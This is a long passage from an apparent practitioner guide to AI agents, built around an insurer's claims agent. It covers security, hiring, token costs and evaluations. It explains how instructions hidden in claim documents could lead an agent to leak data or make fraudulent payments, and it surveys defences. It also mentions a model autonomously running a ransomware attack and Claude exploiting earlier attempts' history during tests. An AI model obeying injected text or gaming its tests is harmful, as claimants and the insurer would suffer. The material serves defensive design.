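The formula assumes that the documents are independent, meaning that whether one gets through doesn't affect whether the others do. Real attacks often break this assumption. If all 500 documents were identical, the filter would probably block all of them or none, so the chance of a breach would be only about 1%, but a breach would let in all 500. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure should do better than 1%. David C distrusts lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

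On average, five of the 500 documents get through the filter, whether or not they are independent. If the agent can pay $50,000 on its own authority, five successful attacks could cost $250,000. Lowering that limit to $500 reduces the maximum loss to $2,500 without any change to the filter.

Filters also flag some honest claims by mistake. With a 1% error rate on these claims, a filter would hold up about 2,000 of the insurer's 200,000 claims a year. A cheap filter is still worth having, but the insurer should design the rest of the system as if the filter weren't there.

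### Working through the claims agent

An engineer can start by listing everything the agent reads and everything it can do, then marking any text that an outsider could have written, any private data, and any actions that reach the outside world.

| Part of the agent | Outside text? | Private data? | Outward action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim forms, letters and invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy database | No | Yes | No |
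| Earlier claims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Request to a weather service | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Email to the claimant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | No | Yes | Yes |

Two rows are easy to get wrong. Earlier claims are in the insurer's own database, but claimants wrote much of the text, so an instruction hidden in an old claim could affect how the model handles a new one. If the model writes the weather request, it could include a customer's details.

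An agent can leak data if it reads outside text, has access to private information and can send information out, because the outside text can tell it to send the private information somewhere. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term that appears in Stanfield IT's *AI agent security risks*. The remedy is to remove one of the three. An insurance claims agent needs claimants' documents and policy records to do its job, so the engineer should remove its ability to send information out. Ordinary code can request the weather instead, using only the postcode and date on the policy system. The model can choose which standard letter to send, while the code fills in the details and uses the address on file.

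Removing private data would not prevent fraudulent payments, because an agent that reads outside text and can make payments could still be tricked into making one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a stricter rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The insurer could follow this rule by having a model with no tools read the invoice and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date, the amount and a cause of damage from a list of ten. A separate program that never sees the invoice would then check the fields against the policy.

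The hidden instruction can now do little except change a field. It might make the model output $4,000 instead of $400, but a claimant could also print $4,000 on the invoice, so the fraud checks that the insurer already needs apply in both cases. If a claims handler makes the decision, they should see the original document as well as the model's summary, because hidden text could slant the summary.

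Next, the engineer gives each part of the system only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. The agent should be able to open only the policy it is working on, using a temporary credential that expires when the claim closes. It should be able to pay only into the bank account on file, and should not be able to change that account. The harness should check permission at every request, because a check made only at start-up can leave access open after circumstances change.

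Large or irreversible actions need a person's approval, and the company, not the model, should decide which actions qualify. If 10% of claims, or 20,000 a year, are above the approval limit and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. A lower limit catches more mistakes but also gives the reviewer more reason to click "approve" without reading.

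The insurer also has to keep logs that the agent can't alter, test the agent with hostile documents before each change, and practise its response to an attack. Attackers usually need several tries, as David C notes, so a run of refused tool requests can be an early warning. In a rehearsal, staff might have to switch off the agent, cancel its credentials, find every claim it handled since the first suspicious document and pass new claims to people. The insurer can then find out before a real attack if nobody knows how to do one of these things.

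The six agencies advise starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A claim for spoiled food fits that advice much better than a health claim does. An insurer that automates health claims takes more risk than the agencies recommend, even if it does everything above. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* notes that the same guidance is relevant to the companies that insurers cover, since those companies are adopting agents too.

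### What the stronger defences cost

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a general system for separating reading from acting. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks rules before every tool call. If an invoice contained a new bank account number, the program's records would show that the number came from the claimant, and the program could block the payment.

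CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents doing office tasks, and agents using it completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The protection doesn't depend on recognising particular wording. But someone has to write the rules, and a plan made in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what a document says. For example, a letter might show that the claimant sold the house before the storm, in which case the agent should look up a different policy.

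According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Claims work is fairly predictable, so a fixed plan limits an insurer's agent less than it would limit one that answers any question a customer might ask. Of the 41 defences in the survey, 33 also need extra computing.

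Another approach is to train the model to resist attacks. *SecOPD* (2026) does this with a form of distillation in which the model learns from its own attempts. The training also affected the model's answers to unrelated mathematics problems. A manual check covered 46 problems that the original model got right and the defended model got wrong. In 20 of them, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem. In 12, the answer was correct but the grading software marked it wrong, often because of its format. Ten answers were incomplete, and only four contained a reasoning error. The defended model may also have solved problems that the original one failed, so the net loss may be smaller than 46. If the final answer switched in a similar way in the insurer's application, a sound recommendation could end with the wrong claim number, which would make it useless to the insurer.

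An insurer that uses a model through an API depends on the developer to retrain it this way. The insurer's own engineers can still build a defence like CaMeL, because it works outside the model.

Any published success rate depends on the attacks in the test, so buyers should be careful with it. SecOPD's AgentDojo results cover 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, but all of them use the same fixed style of attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) addresses this kind of limitation by comparing generated attacks with the standard one on several defences, including CaMeL. It measures both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its normal work. An insurer should ask a vendor for both numbers, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every claim.

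### Who employers want to hire

The share of security job postings that ask for AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The figures cover the G7 countries and compare October 2025 through March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. The total number of security postings grew by 9.5%.

The 28.5% figure for security postings that list AI skills comes from a keyword search, so it includes jobs for analysts who use AI to sort alerts as well as for engineers who protect AI systems. Among postings that mention agents, 42% list skills in securing models and 27% list AI red-teaming, which means attacking a company's own system to find its weaknesses. If the 42% applied to every posting that lists AI skills, about 12% of security postings would involve protecting models. The true share is probably lower, because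 postings that mention agents are likely to be the most specialised.

Median advertised pay in the United States is 14.9% higher for security postings that ask for AI skills than for security postings as a whole. Some of that difference could reflect seniority, as with forward-deployed engineers.

Job postings with a senior title grew 65%, compared with 5.9% for those with a junior title, but this is not good evidence that junior jobs are disappearing. Senior titles make up only 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%. The other 92.6% have neither, and the totals imply that these grew by roughly 5.5% to 7%, about the same as junior postings. Employers are advertising many more senior jobs, or putting "senior" in more titles.

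There is no reliable count of people in AI security jobs, partly because employers disagree about what the jobs are. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), Scott Beale, head of the professional body ISC2, says that banks and hospitals describe these jobs very differently and that hiring needs remain uncertain. ISC2 hopes to have its first guides for employers ready by spring 2027.

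The six agencies advise companies to manage AI security as part of their existing security work. If companies do that, many of these jobs will be existing ones with new duties. An identity and access engineer can restrict what the claims agent may open, and an application security engineer can review its harness. Each title accounts for 7% of security postings in Cisco's data. An applicant who searches only for "AI security engineer" will probably miss these jobs.

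Experience in ordinary security also seems to have kept its value. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (ISC2, 2026) reports a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 62% do not believe AI has reduced the need for basic security skills, while 26% believe it has. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether they now spend less time on hands-on work (35%), more (32%) or the same (33%). These people already have jobs and may overrate the skills that got them there. AI is also taking over tasks that juniors used to learn from, such as sorting alerts and reading logs.

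### Models that find software flaws

AI can now find flaws in ordinary software much faster than people can fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

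Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

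Critics think Anthropic has oversold Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds too much detail and disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Nearly five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of them as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

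Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This argument is weak because withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the ledger, and most of the others are still waiting for a fix. The low number of fixes is better evidence of a shortage of people to check and repair code than of a model that finds nothing useful. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, benefits from the backlog because it sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, but Anthropic also describes human review as the bottleneck.

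For now, this probably means more security work. Someone has to confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Companies that use the software then have to install the updates quickly, because attackers have similar tools. Cisco's report describes a ransomware attack in July 2026 that a language model carried out entirely by itself after getting in through an unpatched service.

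The increase in demand for security work may not last. Companies used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to wait for volunteers. If models become reliable at testing repairs as well as writing them, a small team could clear a backlog that now needs a large team. Demand should last longer for people who can decide which systems to take offline for an update, and when.

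For the insurer, these changes will mostly mean more updates to test and install. The insurer can also use a public model to look for flaws in its own harness, such as a missing permission check. Such a scan could find a way the agent might pay a stranger, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the agent should be able to make payments at all.

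## Keeping the running cost under control

The insurer pays for every token its agent reads or writes. If the harness sends the same documents to the model 30 times, the insurer pays for them 30 times unless an engineer prevents it. The claims agent alone costs little, but the bill grows quickly when a company also gives agents to its programmers.

### What is on the bill

Providers charge separately for input, the tokens a model reads, and output, the tokens it writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed for the same customer, costs much less. Some tools cost extra, such as web search at $10 per 1,000 searches.

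Agents cost more than chat because the harness resends the whole history after every tool result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code.

The cost of a loop follows from simple addition. Suppose the first call sends s tokens and each turn adds t more. The second call sends s + t, the third sends s + 2t, and the last of n calls sends s + (n − 1)t. Together they send:

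**Input tokens = ns + tn(n − 1) ÷ 2**

With 30 turns, a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 new tokens per turn, the total input is 1.17 million tokens. At $3 per million, that costs $3.51. Only 68,000 of those tokens are new, and the rest are repeats, because each turn resends the earlier context. Twice as many turns would therefore use 3.5 times as many tokens.

A typical claim at the insurer uses 50,000 tokens, perhaps six or seven turns with shorter documents. If 5% of claims were like the one above and took 30 turns, they would use more tokens than the other 95% combined. An engineer who wants to cut the bill should therefore look at the longest runs first.

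### Caching repeated text

With prompt caching, the provider saves the intermediate calculations a model performs on the text it reads and reuses them if the next request starts with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input in the 30-turn example costs about $0.53 instead of $3.51.

That figure leaves out the charge for saving text in the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text for five minutes and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. It has made reading from the cache cheaper on its newer models. Reading a cached token costs 5% of the normal price on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on its top public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

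The table shows what the same 30 turns cost at late-2026 prices. It uses the five-minute cache and assumes that 500 of the 2,000 tokens added each turn are output. For Fable 5.2, it also assumes the usual charge for saving text.

| Model | Input without caching | Input with caching | Output | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $9.36 | $0.90 | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.68 | $0.56 | $0.30 | $0.86 |
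| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.34 | $0.39 | $0.15 | $0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.17 | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.27 |

With caching, the Opus run costs about $0.73 per million tokens, so the $1 rate used earlier to estimate the insurer's yearly bill is realistic for a strong model. Without caching, that bill would be about $40,000 instead of $10,000.

Caching also changes which tokens add most to the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the model Kimi K3's list prices. At a low reasoning setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An engineer who looked only at token counts would probably try to shorten the input, though shortening the output could save more.

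If the claims agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval just before its last turn, the five-minute cache expires and the provider reprocesses the whole history. On Opus 5.5, that adds about $0.32 to an $0.86 run. Using the one-hour cache throughout would add about $0.20, so it is worth paying for if most long claims include such a pause.

The best measurements of caching come from Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*. They ran over 500 sessions in which agents searched the web to answer research questions, starting from 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching cut the cost by 79–81% on GPT-5.2, 78–79% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28–41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on how much of the text they cached. They compared these costs with those of sessions in which they prevented caching by putting a random code at the start of every request. OpenAI and Google cache automatically,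 so many of their customers already have much of this saving.

Caching is easy to break without noticing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 produced no error message, because the agent still gave the same answers and only cost more. In PrivateGPT, the instructions began with the time to a fraction of a second, so every request started differently and the provider could never reuse the text that followed. The developer fixed this by giving only the date. In another agent, a component that rebuilt the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%.

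The most common cause, with 37 cases, was code that switched caching on only for certain model names. When a provider renamed a model or released a new one, caching stopped. Zhang and colleagues could count only faults that someone had found and fixed, so others probably remain. An engineer can catch them by tracking the share of input tokens that comes from the cache and setting an alert if it falls.

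### Other ways to spend less

The first thing to try is fewer turns. If the claims agent fetches the policy and the weather record in one turn instead of two, the harness resends the history one fewer time. Doing the work of the 30-turn example in 15 turns, with 4,000 new tokens in each, would cut the input from 1.17 million tokens to 570,000. *FlowPlan* (2026), which compares ways to reduce the tokens that coding agents use, found that avoiding repeated calls saved more than methods that needed a lot of extra computation to shorten the context. The risk is that the agent fetches records it doesn't need.

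Shortening the context is a less reliable way to cut costs. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested tools that compress the output Claude Code reads from other programs. The most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in that output but raised the bill by 6.8%. Compression sometimes led the agent to search again or take extra turns, each of which sent the whole history again. It also caused some wrong answers, including one where the agent used a program to count the lines in a shortened list of search results.

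The saving could never have been large, because tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost. About 75% came from Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, which its users can't edit. The insurer writes its own harness, so it can remove tools the agent never uses.

Routing means sending easy requests to a cheaper model. If the insurer sent 70% of its long claims to Haiku and the rest to Opus, the average cost in the table would fall from $0.86 to about $0.45. However, a water claim that looks easy but has an unusual exclusion could go to the weaker model and come back wrong. Alternatively, the insurer could try every claim on Haiku first and pass the failures to Opus. This saves money if Haiku handles more than about 31% of claims, but only if the harness can detect a bad answer. The harness should choose the model before the loop starts, because one model can't use another's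 cache.

An agent that does repetitive work can also reuse its plans. The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) saves the plan from a finished task and adapts it for similar ones. This cut costs by an average of 50% on five sets of test tasks. An insurer that handles thousands of spoiled-food claims could reuse one plan for most of them, but the agent might then follow the usual steps on a claim that needed different ones.

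Batch processing halves Anthropic's prices for customers who can wait for their answers. It doesn't lower quality, but a 30-turn agent might have to wait 30 times. Batching is better suited to jobs that need one call each, such as sorting the day's post overnight.

Stopping failed runs early saves a lot because the last turns use the most input tokens. In the 30-turn example, the final ten turns account for half of them. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems and found that the models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve. Kimi K2 used about two million more. In the expensive runs, the models often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. They were also poor at predicting their token use, so the harness has to set the limit. Newer models may be better at recognising when to stop.

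A turn limit that is too low will stop some runs just before they succeed. The insurer can choose the limit by running the agent on its 500 closed test claims. If nearly all the successful runs finish within 20 turns, the harness can stop every run at that point and pass the unfinished claims to a person, along with whatever the agent has found.

Companies can also limit what each employee spends. The best evidence on this comes from *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), which followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. The heaviest users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a limit would mostly affect them. But an estimated 36% of their use was unrelated to the code they produced, compared with just over 50% for everyone else. A limit would therefore cut useful work along with waste. Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying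 caching and routing first.

### Cost per successful task

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because some models use more tokens for the same job. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that compared models in pairs. In about a third of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that Qwen-3.5-9B has a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but costs 29% more per question.

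The same thing could happen to the insurer. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 for both input and output. If it took 60 turns to finish a claim that Opus finished in 30, the run would cost $1.42 with caching, compared with $0.86 for Opus.

A model can also cost more to run while using fewer tokens. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million, but Astra cost $235 per attempt and Fable cost $105. Fable also scored higher.

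A better measure is the cost per successful task, which Weinberger and Hozez define as the total bill for all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For the insurer, the calculation should also include the staff time spent on failures. Suppose Haiku handles 80% of long claims correctly and Opus 95%, and each failure takes $10 of a claims handler's time.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
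| Model fees per claim | $0.27 | $0.86 |
| Model fees per successful claim | $0.34 | $0.91 |
| Handler's time per claim, on average | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Total cost per claim | $2.27 | $1.36 |

Haiku is much cheaper on model fees alone, even after allowing for its failures. Once the handler's time is included, it costs two-thirds more than Opus. Opus is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than about $4 to fix, or roughly six minutes of the handler's time at $40 an hour. The success rates are invented, so the insurer would need to measure its own. The calculation also assumes that someone notices each failure, and an unnoticed wrong payment could cost far more than either model.

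### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic's list prices for its top models have also fallen. The older Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5.

Bills have risen anyway, because companies have moved from chat to agents and let them run for longer. An agent that runs constantly can use 700 million tokens a week, according to a start-up founder quoted in The Star's *More more more tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). At $0.73 per million tokens, the rate in the cached Opus example, that would cost about $27,000 a year. The companies that use AI most heavily spend around $7,500 per employee per month, according to Ramp data reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse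 Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

The fastest well-documented growth is at OpenAI. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then a sharp rise from late July. He guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

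These figures are a poor forecast for other companies. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual cost is probably well below the API price, and its researchers have an unusual amount of work for agents to do. Monthly doubling also can't last long, because after another year the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth a day.

Some employers made the problem worse by rewarding heavy use. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. In 2026 many companies changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its ranking. Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张) reports that this limit applies separately to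 each tool. Microsoft also introduced limits, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

Reports of such limits can be exaggerated. A leaked memo seemed to show that Accenture allowed each employee only $29 a month for Claude. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) explains that employees could, with permission, charge further use to a project, and that Accenture denied setting a firm limit.

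Cohen (2026) argues against rationing in *Our AI agent experience*, because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but may not recover from falling behind. Databricks sets no limit for its engineers. The JetBrains data only modestly support Cohen's argument. Engineers made about 10% more commits (saved sets of changes to code) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. Commits don't capture other useful work, such as research and planning. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the extra tokens may not have caused the increase. Even so, the data give companies little reason to encourage token use for its own sake.

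### Who does this work

Hiring data rarely separate cost control from other engineering work, so the evidence of demand for people who do it is indirect. 张 reports growing demand for model routers and for gateways, which are shared services that pass a company's requests to models, record the cost and enforce limits. Microsoft and Databricks sell gateways, and the start-up Factory released a router in June 2026. Sales of these products don't show how many people companies hire, since a company might buy a gateway instead of employing someone to build one.

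Much of the work probably goes to platform engineers and to the people who already manage cloud bills, a field known as FinOps. The Hartford, for example, advertised for a platform engineer to build shared AI services. An applicant could search for "platform engineer" and "FinOps" and look for "gateway", "caching" or "usage monitoring" in the duties. One useful project would be to record which task each agent session served, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, because a record of who used the tokens doesn't show what the company got for them.

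Savings can be large. A developer whose roughly 100 agents used $1.3 million worth of tokens in a month could have cut that to about $300,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Savings are typically smaller. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of three leading coding agents by 18–31% with a controller that learns from earlier tasks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

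At those rates, the insurer would save at most about $3,000 a year on its claims agent, far too little to pay for an engineer. But if it has 100 programmers who each use $1,500 worth of coding agents a month, it pays $1.8 million a year for them and would save between $330,000 and $560,000 at the same rates. Jobs in cost control are therefore most likely at companies that have many programmers or whose products handle millions of requests.

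## Building the tools that keep an application working

A cheaper model, a shorter context or a lower turn limit can change how the claims agent behaves, so the insurer has to check after every change that the agent still handles claims correctly. Engineers use evaluations to check this, and other tools to record what the agent did and contain its mistakes.

### Why a working agent stops working

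A language model can respond differently to the same request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, and therefore succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³). Engineers used to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*.

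Developers also withdraw models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models. A newer model can be better overall and still break an agent that relied on the old model's behavior. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

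A change that helps in one place can do harm in another. In April 2026 Anthropic told its programming agent, Claude Code, to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed the agent's instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and scores fell 3% on one of them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company withdrew the change four days after releasing it and now runs broad tests on every change to those instructions.

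### From real failures to test cases

The work starts with reading traces, which are complete records of what an agent read, did and produced. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends that one person with good judgement read a representative set of traces and write free-form notes on what went wrong, then sort the notes into categories. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls it a common mistake to write the marking criteria before looking at any data. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* adds a decision about whether to fix, measure or just monitor each category.

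Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers reads 100 traces of claims that went wrong. In 40 the agent missed an exclusion, in 25 it used an outdated policy, in 20 it misread an amount, and the other 15 failed for various other reasons. An engineer can stop the agent from using outdated policies by correcting the database search. The missed exclusions need test cases, because any new instruction about them could affect other claims.

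Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. Each case needs the claim, the records available at the time and the correct decision. If two experienced handlers would disagree about the decision, the insurer should rewrite or drop the case.

The set also needs cases where the exclusion doesn't apply. Otherwise an agent could pass every test about slow leaks by refusing all water claims. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the records, because in some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history from earlier attempts.

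### Choosing a grader

Code is the best grader when the answer is clear-cut, such as whether the agent recommended the right payment. It is fast and cheap to run, but it can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test until an Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness. Engineers need to read the traces to tell whether a low score comes from the agent or from the test.

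Developers disagree about whether to grade the agent's steps as well as its result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* shows a test that fails if an agent answers a weather question without searching the web. Anthropic warns that requiring a particular sequence of steps penalises good solutions that the test's designer didn't foresee. The insurer can reasonably require the agent to open the policy at any point before recommending a payment.

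People are better at judging difficult cases, and most teams depend on them. Of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 74% used human checking and 52% used a model as a grader. Three quarters of the teams they interviewed had no standard set of test cases. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also found teams that wanted automated tests but relied heavily on human judgement.

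A model grader is useful for work that code can't judge and people don't have time to read, such as whether thousands of letters explain a decision clearly. Anthropic advises using a separate grader for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown". The grader will still make mistakes, so its raw score is biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula:

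**True pass rate = (measured pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, a measured pass rate of 80% means a true rate of about 83%. The grader's errors also make improvements look smaller. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.6, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as only six.

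Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, evaluate graders at Meta using the same measure that came to 0.6 above, which they call the net detection rate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. One group of graders had been in use for more than a year when Meta first audited it against carefully checked human labels. It scored −0.022 at detecting failures caused by the agent's own limitations. Nobody had noticed the problem because the measures of its individual parts looked acceptable. After repeated audits and revisions, it reached 0.55.

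Human reviewers need checking too. For one Meta agent, the graders were right about whether a task was complete 75.6% of the time, human reviewers 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. A stronger reviewer settled disagreements in the combined process, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Luo and Gao gave no confidence intervals for these figures.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that the best model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 between people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Meta's graders had to follow whole conversations and apply each business's own rules, which is closer to what the insurer needs. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled answers to estimate the true pass rate within a ten-point range. At ten minutes a letter,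 the insurer's handlers could label 200 letters in about 33 hours.

### How many cases are enough

An agent that passes 80% of 200 test cases might do somewhat better or worse on all the claims it could receive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty. If p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases, the 95% margin is:

**Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

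| Test cases | Margin when the agent passes 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,540 | ±2 points |

To halve the margin, the insurer needs four times as many cases.

Comparing two versions of the agent takes fewer cases if both versions handle the same ones. Suppose the old version gets 400 of 500 claims right and the new one 420. If each had handled a different set of 500 claims, the four-point difference would have a margin of ±4.8 and could easily be chance, because one set might simply have been easier. When both versions handle the same 500 claims, only the claims with different results matter. If the new version fixes f claims and breaks b:

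**Margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(f + b − (f − b)² ÷ n) ÷ n**

If the new version fixed 30 claims and broke 10, the margin is ±2.5 points, so the improvement is probably real. To get a margin of ±4 points, the insurer would need about 710 claims per version if it tested each version on different claims, but only about 190 in total if it tested both on the same ones. Someone should still read the ten claims that the new version got wrong, since one of them could involve a very large payment.

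Repeating each test also helps, because it averages out the variation in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, on which two models have to differ by about 11 points before the result is convincing. Comparing the models on the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. But repeating tests can't make up for an unrepresentative set of claims.

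These formulas assume the cases are independent. Miller found the uncertainty was three times as large on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. If most of the insurer's 500 claims came from two storms, the true margin could be much wider than 3.5 points.

### Testing every change and watching live claims

The insurer needs a set of hard cases that show whether the agent is improving, and a regression set of cases it already handles well. The agent should pass nearly all of the regression set. When it starts to pass a hard case reliably, an engineer can move that case to the regression set. Engineers should run both sets after any change to the model, instructions, tools or policy search, and include the cost per task in the results.

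Frequent testing makes it easier to find the change that caused a problem. In *HarnessX* (2026), a model edited agents' harnesses over several rounds. The edits improved scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. But after a build-up of similar edits, one agent's score on a telecoms test fell by 14 points in a single round, or about eight of the test's 55 tasks. It recovered two rounds later.

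Tests before release can't cover every claim customers will send. The insurer can have handlers review 50 random live claims a week without seeing the agent's recommendation. After four weeks it would have 200 reviews and a margin of error of about ±5.5 points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for months. Faster signals include the share of claims the agent approves and the number of turns it takes per claim. A sudden change in either might only be the result of a storm, but engineers can use it to decide which traces to read.

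### What the other tools prevent

| Tool | What it does | Problem it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Chooses what the model sees, runs its tools and stops the loop | Endless loops and unauthorised actions |
| Tracing | Records each model call, tool result and cost | Failures that nobody can explain |
| Gateway | Sends every application's requests to models through one service | Changing each application separately when a model is withdrawn or unavailable |
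| Connector | Gives agents a standard way to use a database or program | Writing a new link for every agent and system |
| Sandbox | Runs code in an isolated environment | Damage to live records |

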